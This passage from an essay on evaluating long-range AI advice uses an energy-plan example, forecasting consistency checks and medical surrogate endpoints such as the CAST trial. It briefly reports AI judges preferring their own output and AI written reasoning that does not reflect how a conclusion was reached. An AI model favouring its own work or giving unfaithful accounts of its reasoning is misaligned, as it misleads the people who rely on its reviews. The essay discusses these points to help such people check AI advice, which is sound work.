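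The advantage of a simulator over a real-world test is that the tester can observe the counterfactual. Alexander describes work at the Forecasting Research Institute with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. The researchers can save a game, play on, then return to the saved position and change one decision. They can play each branch many times to find the range of results under each choice, then compare an AI system's forecast of the difference with the actual difference. Events in Freeciv are easier to forecast than real ones, but the test could still show whether a system that does well on ordinary questions also does well on causal ones.

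### Well calibrated and still wrong

An adviser can't be validated just by passing every forecasting test, even if its short-term predictions keep coming true. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* uses a mathematical model to show why. In the model, each company has an AI agent that chooses from a large catalogue of business plans. The agent predicts the results of each plan, picks the one that looks best, observes only that plan's results and updates its predictions.

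The agents' predictions about their own choices become almost perfect, and each agent chooses the plan it predicts will do best. Yet an agent can go indefinitely without trying a better plan because it underestimated that plan early on. For example, an agent expects plan A to earn $10 million a year and plan B $7 million, but B would actually earn $15 million. It picks A, earns the $10 million it predicted and picks A again. Its forecasts are correct every year, but the company earns $5 million a year less than it could have.

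A manager can break the pattern by adding a new plan to the catalogue, which makes the agent experiment again, but has little reason to do so if profits are already high. The theorem is about simplified agents, and real AI systems can read about other companies' experience, but it still reveals a gap in any forecasting record. If governments repeatedly follow an adviser that recommends reactors, they will learn a lot about the accuracy of its forecasts for reactor costs, but little about the accuracy of its forecasts for what a system based on solar power would have cost.

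### Contradictions between answers

A reviewer can find some errors before any outcome is known. An adviser's answers should together obey the laws of probability, so the reviewer can ask related questions in separate sessions and look for contradictions. The earlier check on whether risks grow correctly over five, ten and twenty-five years is one example.

In *Consistency checks for language model forecasters* (2025), Daniel Paleka and other researchers automated checks for contradictions between a language model's forecasts on many kinds of related questions. They measured the size of a contradiction by how much a bettor could win from it without risk.

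Suppose the adviser gives a 30 per cent chance that reactors will cost more than $9 billion each and a 25 per cent chance that storage will fall below $160. In another session, it gives a 60 per cent chance that at least one of these will happen. These answers are inconsistent, because the chance of at least one can't exceed 30 + 25 = 55 per cent. If the adviser traded tickets at prices matching these chances, each paying $100 if its event happens, a bettor could buy the reactor ticket for $30 and the storage ticket for $25, then sell the adviser an "at least one" ticket for $60, leaving the bettor $5 ahead after the trades.

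| What happens | Bettor receives | Bettor pays | Total profit, with the $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither event | $0 | $0 | $5 |
| One event | $100 | $100 | $5 |
| Both events | $200 | $100 | $105 |

The bettor wins at least $5 whatever happens, so at least one of the adviser's three probabilities must be wrong, though the check doesn't show which. The inconsistency matters because either event would reverse the advice, and the adviser has given two incompatible estimates of how likely that is.

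Paleka and colleagues found that models that contradicted themselves less also tended to have better Brier scores. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 50,000 forecasting questions made from news articles. The training improved its accuracy and greatly improved its results on Paleka's checks for long-term predictions. Both findings suggest that consistency is a sign of skill. But the accuracy scores came from events that resolved soon, so the link might not hold for forecasts about 2055.

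Coherent advice can also be wrong. An adviser that put the chances of the two events at 3 and 2 per cent, and the chance of at least one at 5 per cent, would pass the check even if the true chances were ten times higher. A developer could add a program that adjusts the answers until they agree, which might move a correct answer toward an incorrect one. So passing the check is weak evidence that the advice is accurate, even though a contradiction is good evidence of a fault. The reviewer should run the check on the claims that could reverse the advice, and ask the adviser to explain any large contradiction.

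### Judgement by other people

Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and other researchers described in 2021, rewards careful forecasts on questions that nobody can settle. The organiser forms two groups of skilled forecasters who can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their answer is to the other group's median. If forecasters expect the other group to be well informed and honest, their best strategy is to work out the truth and report it. When the researchers tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked, people paid this way were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy.

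The method is especially useful because it works for the rejected plan. The government could ask both groups what the solar, wind and storage plan would have cost by 2055, and pay them in 2026. If their medians were $96 billion and $101 billion, the reviewer would have good reason to question the adviser's estimate of $120 billion.

However, reciprocal scoring rewards agreement, and people can agree on a mistake. An engineer who knows about a fault in the reactor design, but expects the other group not to know about it, will earn more by leaving it out of the answer. The organiser can reduce this problem by letting both groups read the same evidence, including the engineer's report, before they answer. The method is useless with two copies of the same AI model, because they would agree simply by being identical.

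Experts can also review the adviser's reasoning by tracing its sources, repeating its calculations and looking for options it missed. This will catch errors such as a storage price from 2015 presented as current. However, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) warns that an AI system's written reasoning can be coherent even when it isn't what produced the conclusion, and that this is especially hard to detect before the outcome is known. Reviewers should therefore judge whether the written argument supports the recommendation, without assuming that the argument explains how the system reached it.

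The reviewer can also test the experts, for example by planting 20 errors in a copy of the plan before they read it. If they find 14 of the planted errors and 7 genuine ones, they have probably found about 70 per cent of the genuine errors, and about three remain. This assumes that genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones. The most serious errors, such as an assumption that every expert shares, may be harder to find.

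### Judgement by other AI systems

Rival AI models can review a long plan in minutes, and a government can afford to use several. But their reviews may be biased. Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. Turtel and colleagues write that a model acting as judge can pass its biases on to the model it trains.

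Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, found that models were no more optimistic about their own proposed changes than other models were, with a gap of 0.01 standard deviations (95 per cent interval −0.06 to 0.08). The results may differ because Bansal and colleagues asked models to predict a number that an experiment would soon settle, whereas Epoch AI's models judged the quality of finished work. Judging an energy plan is more like judging finished work, so the adviser's own model shouldn't be the judge, and the reviewer should not tell the judge who wrote each plan.

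Using rival models doesn't make their judgements independent. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* found an average correlation of 0.62 between six models' squared errors on recent questions. Part of this correlation arises because some questions are hard for every forecaster. But if five reviewers' errors were correlated to that degree, they would provide about as much information as 1.4 independent reviewers. A person reviewing the reactor plan should therefore not treat approval from five models as five independent approvals. The models' objections are more useful than their approval, because a person can check whether a specific objection is correct.

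Another proposal is to let later AI systems grade today's advice. The government would file the electricity plan in 2026 and agree that the most trusted AI system available in 2036 will rate it on a fixed scale. The later system would have ten more years of price data and might be much better at analysis. Forecasters would predict its rating when the plan is filed, giving the government a figure to use immediately.

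It would still be unknown how the rejected plan would have turned out, and in 2036 the result of the reactor plan would be unknown too. The future judge might also rate the advice by what happened rather than by what anyone could have known in 2026. Instructing it to ignore later events probably wouldn't work, because such instructions have worked poorly in hindcasts. The parties would need to agree on who chooses the judge, because a supplier could otherwise pick its own latest model. Forecasting the rating also rewards people for guessing the judge's opinions, including any bias in favour of plans written by AI.

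### Whether bad strategy reveals itself

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, discussing whether AI systems could take over research on AI safety, has argued that some work is hard for people to evaluate directly. Even where there is a clear later measure, such as whether a business strategy made money, results arrive slowly and there are few to learn from. His argument counts against some people's view that checking advice so carefully is excessive because bad advice will eventually become obvious.

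A critic replied that such cases are unusual. A company that hires a bad head of marketing will notice the lack of customers, and one with a bad technical chief will notice that its website doesn't work. People also reached the moon without practising on earlier moon landings, so long projects don't require long training. An investor could give an AI system $100,000 without understanding its strategy, and promise a reward only if it returned $1 billion and a year of checks found no wrongdoing. The critic accepted that some work, such as designing a bridge or making AI safe, is different because failure may come late and be catastrophic.

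The electricity plan is more like the bridge than the marketing department. A company can replace its head of marketing within months, but by the time anyone knows that the reactors cost too much, the country will have signed the contracts and spent much of the money. The critic is still right that time exposes many bad strategies, and that a capable system might plan well over decades without training on decades of results.

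Some bad advice is never discovered, because nobody sees how the rejected plan would have turned out. The investor in the critic's example can compare the result with a target of $1 billion, but the government has no such figure.

Before the moon landing, engineers flew a series of test missions, each of which could have exposed a fault while there was still time to fix it. So the landing isn't evidence that its funders could have waited until the end to judge the work.

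## What medicine learned from proxy endpoints

The test flights before the moon landing gave useful warnings because a fault in a test flight could also have wrecked the landing. A proxy endpoint, such as the time taken to build the first reactor, needs a similar connection to the late outcome. Medical researchers have used proxies for decades, and they could often wait for the late outcome to check whether the proxy had predicted it correctly.

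### Why trials use proxies

In a randomised trial, patients are assigned by chance to a treatment, or to a placebo or another treatment. The outcome that matters most is often death, which may be rare or many years away. The main reason for using a proxy is that an earlier or more frequent event allows a shorter or smaller trial (Prentice 1989, *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*). Another reason is that some outcomes, such as pain or quality of life, are hard to measure (Alonso and Molenberghs 2008, *Surrogate end points*).

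Proxy endpoints can save years. In trials of drugs for HER2-positive breast cancer, about 13 years passed before 20 per cent of patients had died, but only about 6 years passed before 20 per cent had either died or had their cancer return, as Buyse, Saad and colleagues report in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (2022).

Trials that use a proxy endpoint can also be smaller. If a cancer treatment reduces deaths by a quarter, from 6 to 4.5 per cent of patients, researchers need about 3,460 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. If cancer returns in 24 per cent of untreated patients and the treatment reduces that by a quarter too, to 18 per cent, a trial that measures recurrence needs about 720 in each group.

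Regulators accept many trials that rely on proxy endpoints. According to *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Using Information-Theoretic Measure of Association*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on at least one proxy in 55 of its 83 cancer drug approvals between 2009 and 2014.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These are a bad sign. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, cite a death rate four times as high among patients with more than ten extra beats an hour. Several drugs could suppress the beats, and doctors expected that this would prevent sudden deaths. They came to prescribe such drugs to hundreds of thousands of patients a year, according to DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in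 *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*

Nobody had shown that the drugs saved lives. Earlier studies had found no reduction in the long-term risk of sudden death. A trial record kept by Washington University in St. Louis lists the possible explanations: the wrong drugs, too few patients, the wrong patients, or a treatment that doesn't affect mortality. Researchers therefore began a pilot study in 1983 to find out which drugs worked best and how safe they were. They divided 502 patients among four drugs and a placebo and followed each patient for a year. With about a hundred patients in each group, they could see which drugs suppressed extra beats but had little chance of detecting a difference in deaths.

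The full trial, CAST, began in June 1987 at 27 centres, with a planned enrolment of 4,400 patients, according to Veeva's copy of its registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The trial tested encainide, flecainide and moricizine in patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, but few or no symptoms.

Before assigning anyone to a group, doctors tried the drugs on each patient and kept only the patients in whom a drug suppressed the extra beats. By the end of March 1989, they had recruited 2,309 patients and kept 1,727. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who then got the drug and who got a placebo. Even the placebo group therefore consisted of people in whom a drug had improved the proxy, so if suppressing extra beats saved lives, it should have done so in the patients who got the drug.

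In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients on them were dying. Echt and colleagues published the final counts two years later, covering an average follow-up of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
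| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one additional death for every 21 patients who took them. In later summaries, Alonso and Molenberghs write that the drugs doubled the death rate, and DeMets and colleagues write that they tripled it. By the final counts, the drugs multiplied the death rate by 2.4. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) gave a ratio of 2.5 for deaths, but also a ratio of 3.6 for arrhythmia deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests combined, which may explain the claim that the death rate tripled.

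Other early measurements would not have revealed the danger, because fainting, new heart attacks, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were equally common in both groups. Even after the trial, Echt and colleagues could not explain how the drugs had killed people.

The investigators continued with moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they changed the rules to recruit patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmia, who presumably had more to gain from treatment. In August 1991, they again stopped early because of excess deaths.

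### How a drug can improve the proxy and increase deaths

A treatment can make the final outcome worse even though it improves the proxy and improving the proxy is good for patients. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

Suppose 6 per cent of untreated patients die. A drug suppresses extra beats in 80 per cent of those who take it, and suppression alone would reduce their risk to 2 per cent. The other 20 per cent would still face a 6 per cent risk, so deaths should fall to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6, or 2.8 per cent. But the drug also harms the heart in some other way, adding 5 percentage points to everyone's risk.

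| Patients | Risk of death expected from suppression alone | Risk with the direct harm |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, extra beats suppressed (80%) | 2% | 7% |
| Treated, extra beats continue (20%) | 6% | 11% |
| All treated | 2.8% | 7.8% |
| Untreated | 6% | 6% |

The drug changes the heartbeat as its makers promised but still raises deaths from 6 to 7.8 per cent. Any direct harm above 3.2 percentage points would have made it worse than no treatment.

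The drug's harm is visible only when treated patients are compared with untreated ones. Among treated patients, 7 per cent of those with suppressed beats die, compared with 11 per cent of the rest, so a doctor who saw only treated patients would get the impression that the drug saves those in whom it works.

A proxy can also fail simply because it is a sign of the problem and not a cause of harm. If extra heartbeats are just a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would save nobody, and any side effect would leave patients worse off. Either explanation would fit the results of CAST.

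### Prentice's criterion

Prentice set out a formal test for proxies in 1989, the same year as the first CAST results. By his definition, a proxy is valid if researchers can test whether a treatment affects the true outcome by testing whether it affects the proxy. This requires the proxy to capture the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. Once researchers know a patient's proxy result, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve their prediction of the true outcome.

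With T for the true outcome, S for the proxy and Z for the treatment, the criterion is

f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

where f(T | S) is the probability distribution of the outcome among patients with a given value of the proxy. The invented drug fails. Among patients whose extra beats continue, 11 per cent of those on the drug die, compared with 6 per cent of those without it. The proxy is the same but the risk is different, so the drug must affect survival by another route.

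A proxy can meet the criterion for one kind of treatment and fail it for another. Prentice gives the example of smoking records, which might stand in for lung cancer in a comparison of health education programmes. They would be useless in a trial of a drug meant to prevent lung cancer, because the drug could work without changing how much anyone smokes.

The criterion is hard to apply. Researchers can check whether a treatment has any remaining effect after they account for the proxy, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists, especially in a small trial. To get around this, statisticians tried to estimate the share of the treatment's effect that passes through the proxy:

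PE = 1 − β_S/β

The share of a treatment's effect that a proxy explains is 1 − β_S/β, where β is the treatment's whole effect on the outcome and β_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for the proxy. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) reports this share for two large trials of ovarian cancer drugs, using time until the cancer progressed as the proxy for survival. The whole effect was 0.149 and the remaining effect was −0.051, so the proxy "explained" 134 per cent of the benefit. In a trial of a treatment for failing eyesight, the estimate was 61 per cent, with a confidence interval from −19 to 141 per cent.

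Proxies can also capture only part of a treatment's effect. Doctors treating HIV in the early 1990s followed patients' CD4 count, the number of a type of immune cell in the blood. In a 1993 analysis of the drug zidovudine, listed in a history compiled by the National Academies, this count accounted for some of the drug's effect on the time to a serious event but did not meet Prentice's criterion. A guideline for reporting trials, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice".

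### Predicting a patient and predicting a treatment

Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and their colleagues replaced the single test with two measurements, using data from several randomised trials. Within each trial, they examined whether patients who did well on the proxy also tended to do well on the final outcome, after adjusting for treatment. Across trials, they measured how well the treatment's estimated effect on the proxy in trial i, αᵢ, predicted its estimated effect on the final outcome, βᵢ.

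Both results can be expressed as an R², which runs from 0 (no use for prediction) to 1 (perfect prediction). The patient-level R² helps a doctor whose patient's tumour has shrunk and who wants to know how long the patient is likely to live. The trial-level R² helps someone deciding whether to approve a new drug.

Suppose three drugs reduced cancer recurrence by 4, 8 and 12 percentage points, and reduced deaths by 2, 4 and 6 points. A fourth drug that reduces recurrence by 10 points should then reduce deaths by about 5. But if the three drugs had reduced deaths by 3, 0 and 1 points, the fourth drug's effect on recurrence would be a poor guide to its effect on deaths. That would be true even if, in all three trials, patients without a recurrence had lived much longer than those with one.

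Some breast cancer patients receive drugs before surgery, and in some of them, pathologists find no remaining cancer in the tissue the surgeon removes, which is called a complete response. An analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients found that patients with a complete response relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.44). Across trials, however, a drug's effect on the complete response rate explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death (R² = 0.03, confidence interval 0 to 0.25).

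Some researchers still defended complete response as a proxy, noting that there were only 12 trials, which compared very different treatments and mixed several types of breast cancer. Those are fair reasons to doubt that the true R² is as low as 0.03. But as Buyse and colleagues reply in their 2022 review, patient-level evidence can't replace trial-level evidence, even when the trial-level evidence is flawed.

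A proxy can correlate with survival across patients even when a treatment's effect on the proxy doesn't predict its effect on survival. One reason is that the treatment may also affect survival without acting through the proxy. This can produce the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the proxy but shortens survival. Another is that patients with less dangerous tumours may do better on both measures, whatever treatment they get. Similarly, reactors that were built quickly may have produced cheap power because their designs were simple, which would not show that building a complicated reactor faster saves money.

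The third reason, which they consider arguably the most important, is that doctors act on the proxy. If a tumour has not disappeared by the time of surgery, the doctor may prescribe stronger drugs afterwards. Patients given the less effective first drug then get this extra treatment more often, and may live just as long as patients given the better one. This can remove the trial-level link between the proxy and survival even when the proxy is part of the process that kills patients.

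### Proxies that held up

For HER2-positive breast cancer, the time until recurrence or death passed both tests of a proxy for survival. In eight trials with 21,480 patients, its patient-level correlation with survival was 0.90 and its trial-level R² was 0.85. Part of this agreement is automatic because a death counts in both measures, and the researchers left out one trial whose result did not fit. The evidence is still much stronger than for complete response, and using this proxy could halve the length of a trial.

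The 2022 review lists similar successes in early colon cancer, stomach cancer and melanoma, and in localised prostate cancer, where the proxy is the cancer's spread. DeMets and colleagues add blood pressure, which researchers have validated as a proxy in trials of drugs that lower it. The record is worse in advanced cancer. For most of the solid tumours studied using patients' individual data, neither tumour shrinkage nor the time until the cancer progresses has proved an acceptable proxy for survival.

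| Proxy and late outcome | Evidence | Trial-level R² (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete response, for relapse or death in breast cancer | 12 trials, 11,955 patients | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
| Recurrence or death, for survival in HER2-positive breast cancer | 8 trials, 21,480 patients | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Time to progression or death, for survival in advanced colorectal cancer, older trials | 10 trials, 1,744 patients | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
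| The same, later analysis | 22 trials, 16,762 patients | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |

The two colorectal results show that a good proxy can become unreliable. In the older trials, patients whose cancer progressed had few other treatments, so a drug that delayed progression also delayed death. Later patients could turn to newer drugs, so their survival depended more on what happened after progression. Anyone who validated the proxy in the older trials and kept using it would have become overconfident in its predictions, even without making a new mistake.

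Proxies can also hide benefits. Checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack tumours, may keep working for a long time. In 24 trials of these drugs, the effect on survival had a correlation of 0.57 with the effect on tumour shrinkage, but only 0.42 with the effect on time until progression. DeMets and colleagues think that time until progression misses the drugs' long-term effects, so a regulator who relied on it might reject a drug that extends lives.

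### Baker's five criteria

Stuart Baker, a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute, proposed five conditions for relying on a proxy in a new trial, two of them statistical and three dependent on medical knowledge. The statistical conditions start from past trials that measured both the proxy and the late outcome. The analyst plots each treatment's effect on the outcome against its effect on the proxy and fits a straight line through zero, so that a treatment with no effect on the proxy has no predicted effect on the outcome.

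| Condition | What it requires | What would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable sample size | Predicting the late effect from the proxy does not take too many more patients than observing it directly | A link so loose that the trial would need several times as many patients |
| Clear separation | The predictions for the weakest and strongest past treatments differ by more than the width of the prediction band | A nearly flat line, as the R² of 0.03 for complete response suggests |
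| Similar mechanism | The new treatment works in much the same way as the past ones | Judging checkpoint inhibitors by a proxy validated for chemotherapy |
| Similar later treatment | Doctors respond to the proxy as they did in the past trials | Colorectal cancer after new drugs arrived |
| Low risk of late harm | Serious side effects are unlikely after the proxy has been measured | Encainide and flecainide |

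The first condition is compatible with the point that proxies make trials smaller, because the two concern different goals. A trial needs fewer patients to detect an effect on recurrence than an effect on deaths. But using recurrence to estimate how many deaths the treatment will prevent adds another source of error, and reducing that error takes more patients. If the ratio is 1.6, a trial that would have needed 1,000 patients needs 1,600, and the researchers have to decide whether the years saved justify enrolling 600 more.

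The second condition requires a score above 1. Suppose the line predicts no reduction in deaths for the weakest past treatment and 10 fewer deaths per 100 patients for the strongest. If the prediction band is 8 deaths wide, the score is 10/8, or 1.25, which passes. If the band is 20 deaths wide, the score is 0.5, and the proxy could hardly distinguish the best treatment from a useless one.

The fifth condition is the hardest to check, because researchers who stop a trial once they have measured the proxy will not see later harm. They have to judge the risk from what they know about how the treatment works, and before CAST they judged it wrongly. A trial with a proxy is therefore least likely to reveal failures that nobody has anticipated.

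These conditions are meant for trials that could change medical practice, and researchers can relax them for an exploratory study.

### Accelerated approval

Refusing every unproven proxy would also lead to deaths. Patients with a fatal disease can't wait 13 years for a trial to finish, so during the AIDS epidemic researchers judged new drugs by CD4 count despite doubts about that proxy. In 1992 the FDA adopted a compromise called accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious or life-threatening illness based on a proxy while studies continue to test whether patients benefit.

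For accelerated approval, a proxy only needs to be reasonably likely to predict the benefit. The FDA accepts complete response in breast cancer on this basis, but wants evidence on long-term outcomes before it grants full approval. Buyse and his co-authors find this position ambiguous because nobody has shown that complete response works as a proxy at the trial level. They still consider the position clinically defensible because doctors can use each patient's response to choose the next treatment.

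How well the compromise works depends on what happens after approval. Suppose a drug prevents 300 deaths a year, and approving it on a proxy gets it to patients seven years sooner. Early approval then saves 2,100 lives. Now suppose the drug from the surrogate paradox also gets early approval, and 200,000 new patients take it each year. It raises their risk of death by 1.8 percentage points, so each year on sale causes 3,600 additional deaths, more than early approval of the first drug prevents in all seven years.

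The follow-up study must therefore produce results quickly, and the regulator must be willing to withdraw a drug that fails. A government acting on partly validated advice would have to be equally willing to stop. CAST shows that researchers can run such a study after doctors have adopted a treatment. The trial produced a clear result within two years because the harm was large and came early. Detecting a smaller or later harm would have required a larger trial or more time, and patients would have kept taking the drugs meanwhile.

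Insurers can use a similar arrangement. *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* (Webb, Berg and colleagues, 2024) describes coverage with evidence development, in which Medicare, the American public insurer, can pay for a test while researchers gather the definitive evidence. That evidence can later show whether the proxy predicted the final outcome.

### Cancer screening

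Cancer screening trials resemble tests of long-horizon advice more closely than drug trials do, because most participants are healthy and for many years few die of the cancer being screened for. *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* (Long, Roy and colleagues, 2026) mentions an American breast screening trial that enrolled 62,000 women and followed them for 18 years. An American lung screening trial needed more than 50,000 people and over seven years to show a 20 per cent fall in lung cancer deaths.

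Survival time after diagnosis and the number of early cancers found are misleading measures of whether cancer screening saves lives. A man who is diagnosed with cancer at 67 and dies of it at 70 survives for three years after diagnosis. If screening had found the same cancer at 63, he would have survived for seven years after diagnosis but still died at 70. Counting early cancers is misleading because some of them would never have caused harm. In trials of chest X-rays, doctors found more lung cancers in the screened groups but didn't prevent any more deaths.

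The leading candidate is the number of people whose cancer is already advanced when it is first diagnosed. If screening works by catching cancers early, that number should fall. In the figures Webb and colleagues collected, deaths often fall when advanced diagnoses fall, but by very different amounts.

| Cancer and evidence | Fall in advanced cancers | Fall in deaths from that cancer |
|---|---|---|
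| Prostate, European trial | 48% | 21% |
| Lung, American trial of CT scans | 21% | 20% |
| Breast, county data on mammography | 24% | 41% |
| Ovary, UK trial | 10% | 4% |

The ratio from the prostate trial would have predicted a 9 per cent fall in lung cancer deaths, less than half the actual fall. The two ovarian results are also compatible with no effect. Screening in the ovarian trial did reduce diagnoses at stage IV, the most advanced, by a statistically significant 25 per cent, so a planner who had chosen stage IV diagnoses as the proxy would have judged the screening a success.

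One could try to settle the matter with the trial-level method, but few screening trials have the data it needs. Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026) note in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* that fewer than 60 randomised trials have compared any cancer screening with none and reported both deaths and a proxy such as stage. Three recent reviews of these trials reached very different conclusions.

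Sasieni and colleagues simulated sets of cancer screening trials in which they knew how screening affected deaths. When screening saved lives entirely by reducing advanced cancers, making advanced cancers a perfect proxy, the correlation across trials between reductions in advanced cancers and reductions in deaths was only 0.61. When screening reduced advanced cancers but saved no lives, the correlation was still 0.41. A reviewer who saw a correlation of 0.5 could not tell which case was true.

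Long and colleagues simulated ten trials with 20,000 people in each group, in which screening had no effect on either advanced cancers or deaths. They then fitted a line to the estimated effects, as some published reviews had done. They repeated this 100 times, and in 94 of the repetitions the line wrongly suggested that advanced cancer was a good proxy. By chance, the unscreened group in one trial may include a few more people with advanced cancer and therefore have a few more deaths, so screening seems to have reduced both. In the next trial, the screened group may have more of both. The points then line up as though screening's effect on advanced cancer predicted its effect on deaths.

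Giving more weight to larger trials would not have helped, since all the simulated trials were the same size. The remedy is a statistical model that allows for the chance error in each trial's estimates, so a reader who sees a high trial-level R² should check whether the analysts used one.

Sasieni and colleagues go further, arguing that by the time there are enough trials of a new type of screening to validate a proxy, there will also be enough to measure its effect on deaths directly. They would rather rely on reasoning about causes, supported by smaller studies of each step. They use attendance as an example of how correlations can mislead. In a set of similar trials, those in which more people came for screening would prevent more deaths, so attendance would look like an excellent proxy. But in a new trial, nearly everyone might attend, and those who tested positive might then wait so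 long for a diagnosis that screening did them no good.

The NHS in England has tested this approach in a trial of Galleri, a blood test in which an AI algorithm checks fragments of DNA for signs of many cancers. Half of the roughly 142,000 participants had the test every year for three years, and the main outcome was advanced cancers. According to Webb and colleagues, health officials had planned to offer the test to a million more people if early results were good, and to start a national programme in 2026. The officials had not published their criteria for good results.

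The results appeared in September 2026. Annual testing did not significantly reduce diagnoses at stages III and IV across 12 types of cancer chosen in advance, as Levin-Scherz reports in *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III* (2026). An editorial published with them concluded that the test was not ready for use across the population. Experts have disagreed about the test: an FDA committee split over it, and one member changed his vote twice, according to McGill University's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?*

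The disappointing proxy result does not prove that Galleri saves no lives. Screening may have an effect too small for the trial to detect, and it could prevent deaths by finding early cancers even earlier, without changing the number found late. A good result would also have left the effect on deaths uncertain, because tumours that release enough DNA for a blood test to detect may be more aggressive, and some could be fatal even when found early. Sasieni, who is also the first author of the Galleri results, has an interest in how people judge this proxy, but wants any trial that uses it to measure deaths as well.

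The NHS trial was designed to follow participants for six years after the last one joined, to see whether testing reduces cancer deaths. The US National Cancer Institute chose a slower route, starting with a four-year study of several blood tests to help it design a trial that measures deaths. Webb and colleagues warn that such tests are changing so quickly that one could be obsolete by the time a ten-year trial shows whether it saves lives.

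## Choosing early indicators for a long-range recommendation

A drug regulator considering a proxy can look up earlier trials that measured both the proxy and survival. A government that wants to know by 2030 whether its reactor plan is going wrong has no such trials to consult. It should choose early indicators whose results will be known two to five years after the decision, between 2028 and 2031, while most of the money is still unspent.

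### Questions to ask about each candidate

The reviewer should trace the causal path from each candidate indicator to the cost of power in 2055, then check whether the recommended action could worsen that outcome by another route, as the heart drugs did. The reviewer must also find out whether past actions that improved the indicator also improved the outcome. The table applies these questions to four candidates.

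| Indicator | Path to the outcome | Harm that could bypass it | Evidence from past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of 2030, the first reactor is over a year behind its contract schedule | Delay adds wages and interest to the cost of a reactor | The builder meets early dates by putting off the hardest work | Schedules and final costs of earlier reactors |
| In 2029, storage sells abroad for less than $160 per kilowatt-hour | Cheap storage lowers the cost of the rejected plan | Land, permits and grid connection stay expensive at home | Many years of prices from many countries |
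| In 2028, the government pays over 5 per cent to borrow for the plan | Interest raises the cost of both plans, but more for reactors, which take longer to build | Rates rise after 2028 | Long records, in which "no change" was the best simple forecast |
| In 2029, fewer than half of voters support the programme | Low support makes cancellation more likely | A new government cancels a popular programme to save money | Few cases, with differently worded polls |

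A late first reactor would show that the chosen plan is doing worse than promised, but the solar plan might have disappointed too. The storage price is useful because it helps show how the rejected solar plan would have done. The reviewer should avoid measures that could look the same whether the plan is going well or badly. Low construction spending in 2030, for instance, could mean that the builder is efficient or that it has built very little.

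### How far a warning should change confidence

Suppose the reviewer is 70 per cent confident that the reactor plan is sound, meaning it will turn out better than the solar plan. The reviewer also judges that the first reactor would be over a year late in 70 per cent of unsound plans and 10 per cent of sound ones. Out of 100 such plans, 70 would be sound and 30 unsound.

| | Sound plans | Unsound plans | Chance that the plan is sound |
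|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 7 | 21 | 7/28, or 25% |
| No warning | 63 | 9 | 63/72, or 87.5% |

A warning therefore lowers confidence from 70 to 25 per cent, and no warning raises it to 87.5 per cent. These figures depend heavily on the rate of false alarms. First reactors might often be late even in good programmes, and if 30 per cent of sound plans had the delay, a warning would lower confidence only to 50 per cent.

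The reviewer can also check whether an adviser's figures are consistent. Its confidence after a warning and its confidence without one, weighted by the chance of each outcome, should average to its starting confidence. Here the chance of a warning is 28 per cent, and the adviser's confidence would be 25 per cent after a warning and 87.5 per cent without one. The average is 0.28 × 25 + 0.72 × 87.5 = 70 per cent, which matches the starting figure. If an adviser would lose confidence after a warning but gain none without one, its figures are inconsistent.

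A second indicator helps most when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Two warnings with unrelated errors, each as reliable as the delay, would together lower confidence to about 5 per cent. But a cost overrun on the first reactor may add little information beyond the delay, in which case confidence should stay close to 25 per cent.

### Ranking indicators with conditional trees

Experts can usually suggest more indicators than a government can watch. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way of finding the most informative ones. It interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which earlier events would most change their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The interviews produced 75 questions, such as whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years from 2023 to 2030.

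The experts expressed their views as conditional trees, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes as simplified Bayesian networks. A tree divides at each early event, and each branch has its own probability for the late outcome. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts, and the researchers used these to calculate each question's value of information. The average tree question due to resolve in 2030 was nine times more informative than popular AI questions on two forecasting sites (p = 0.025). Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) later opened ten questions to the public.

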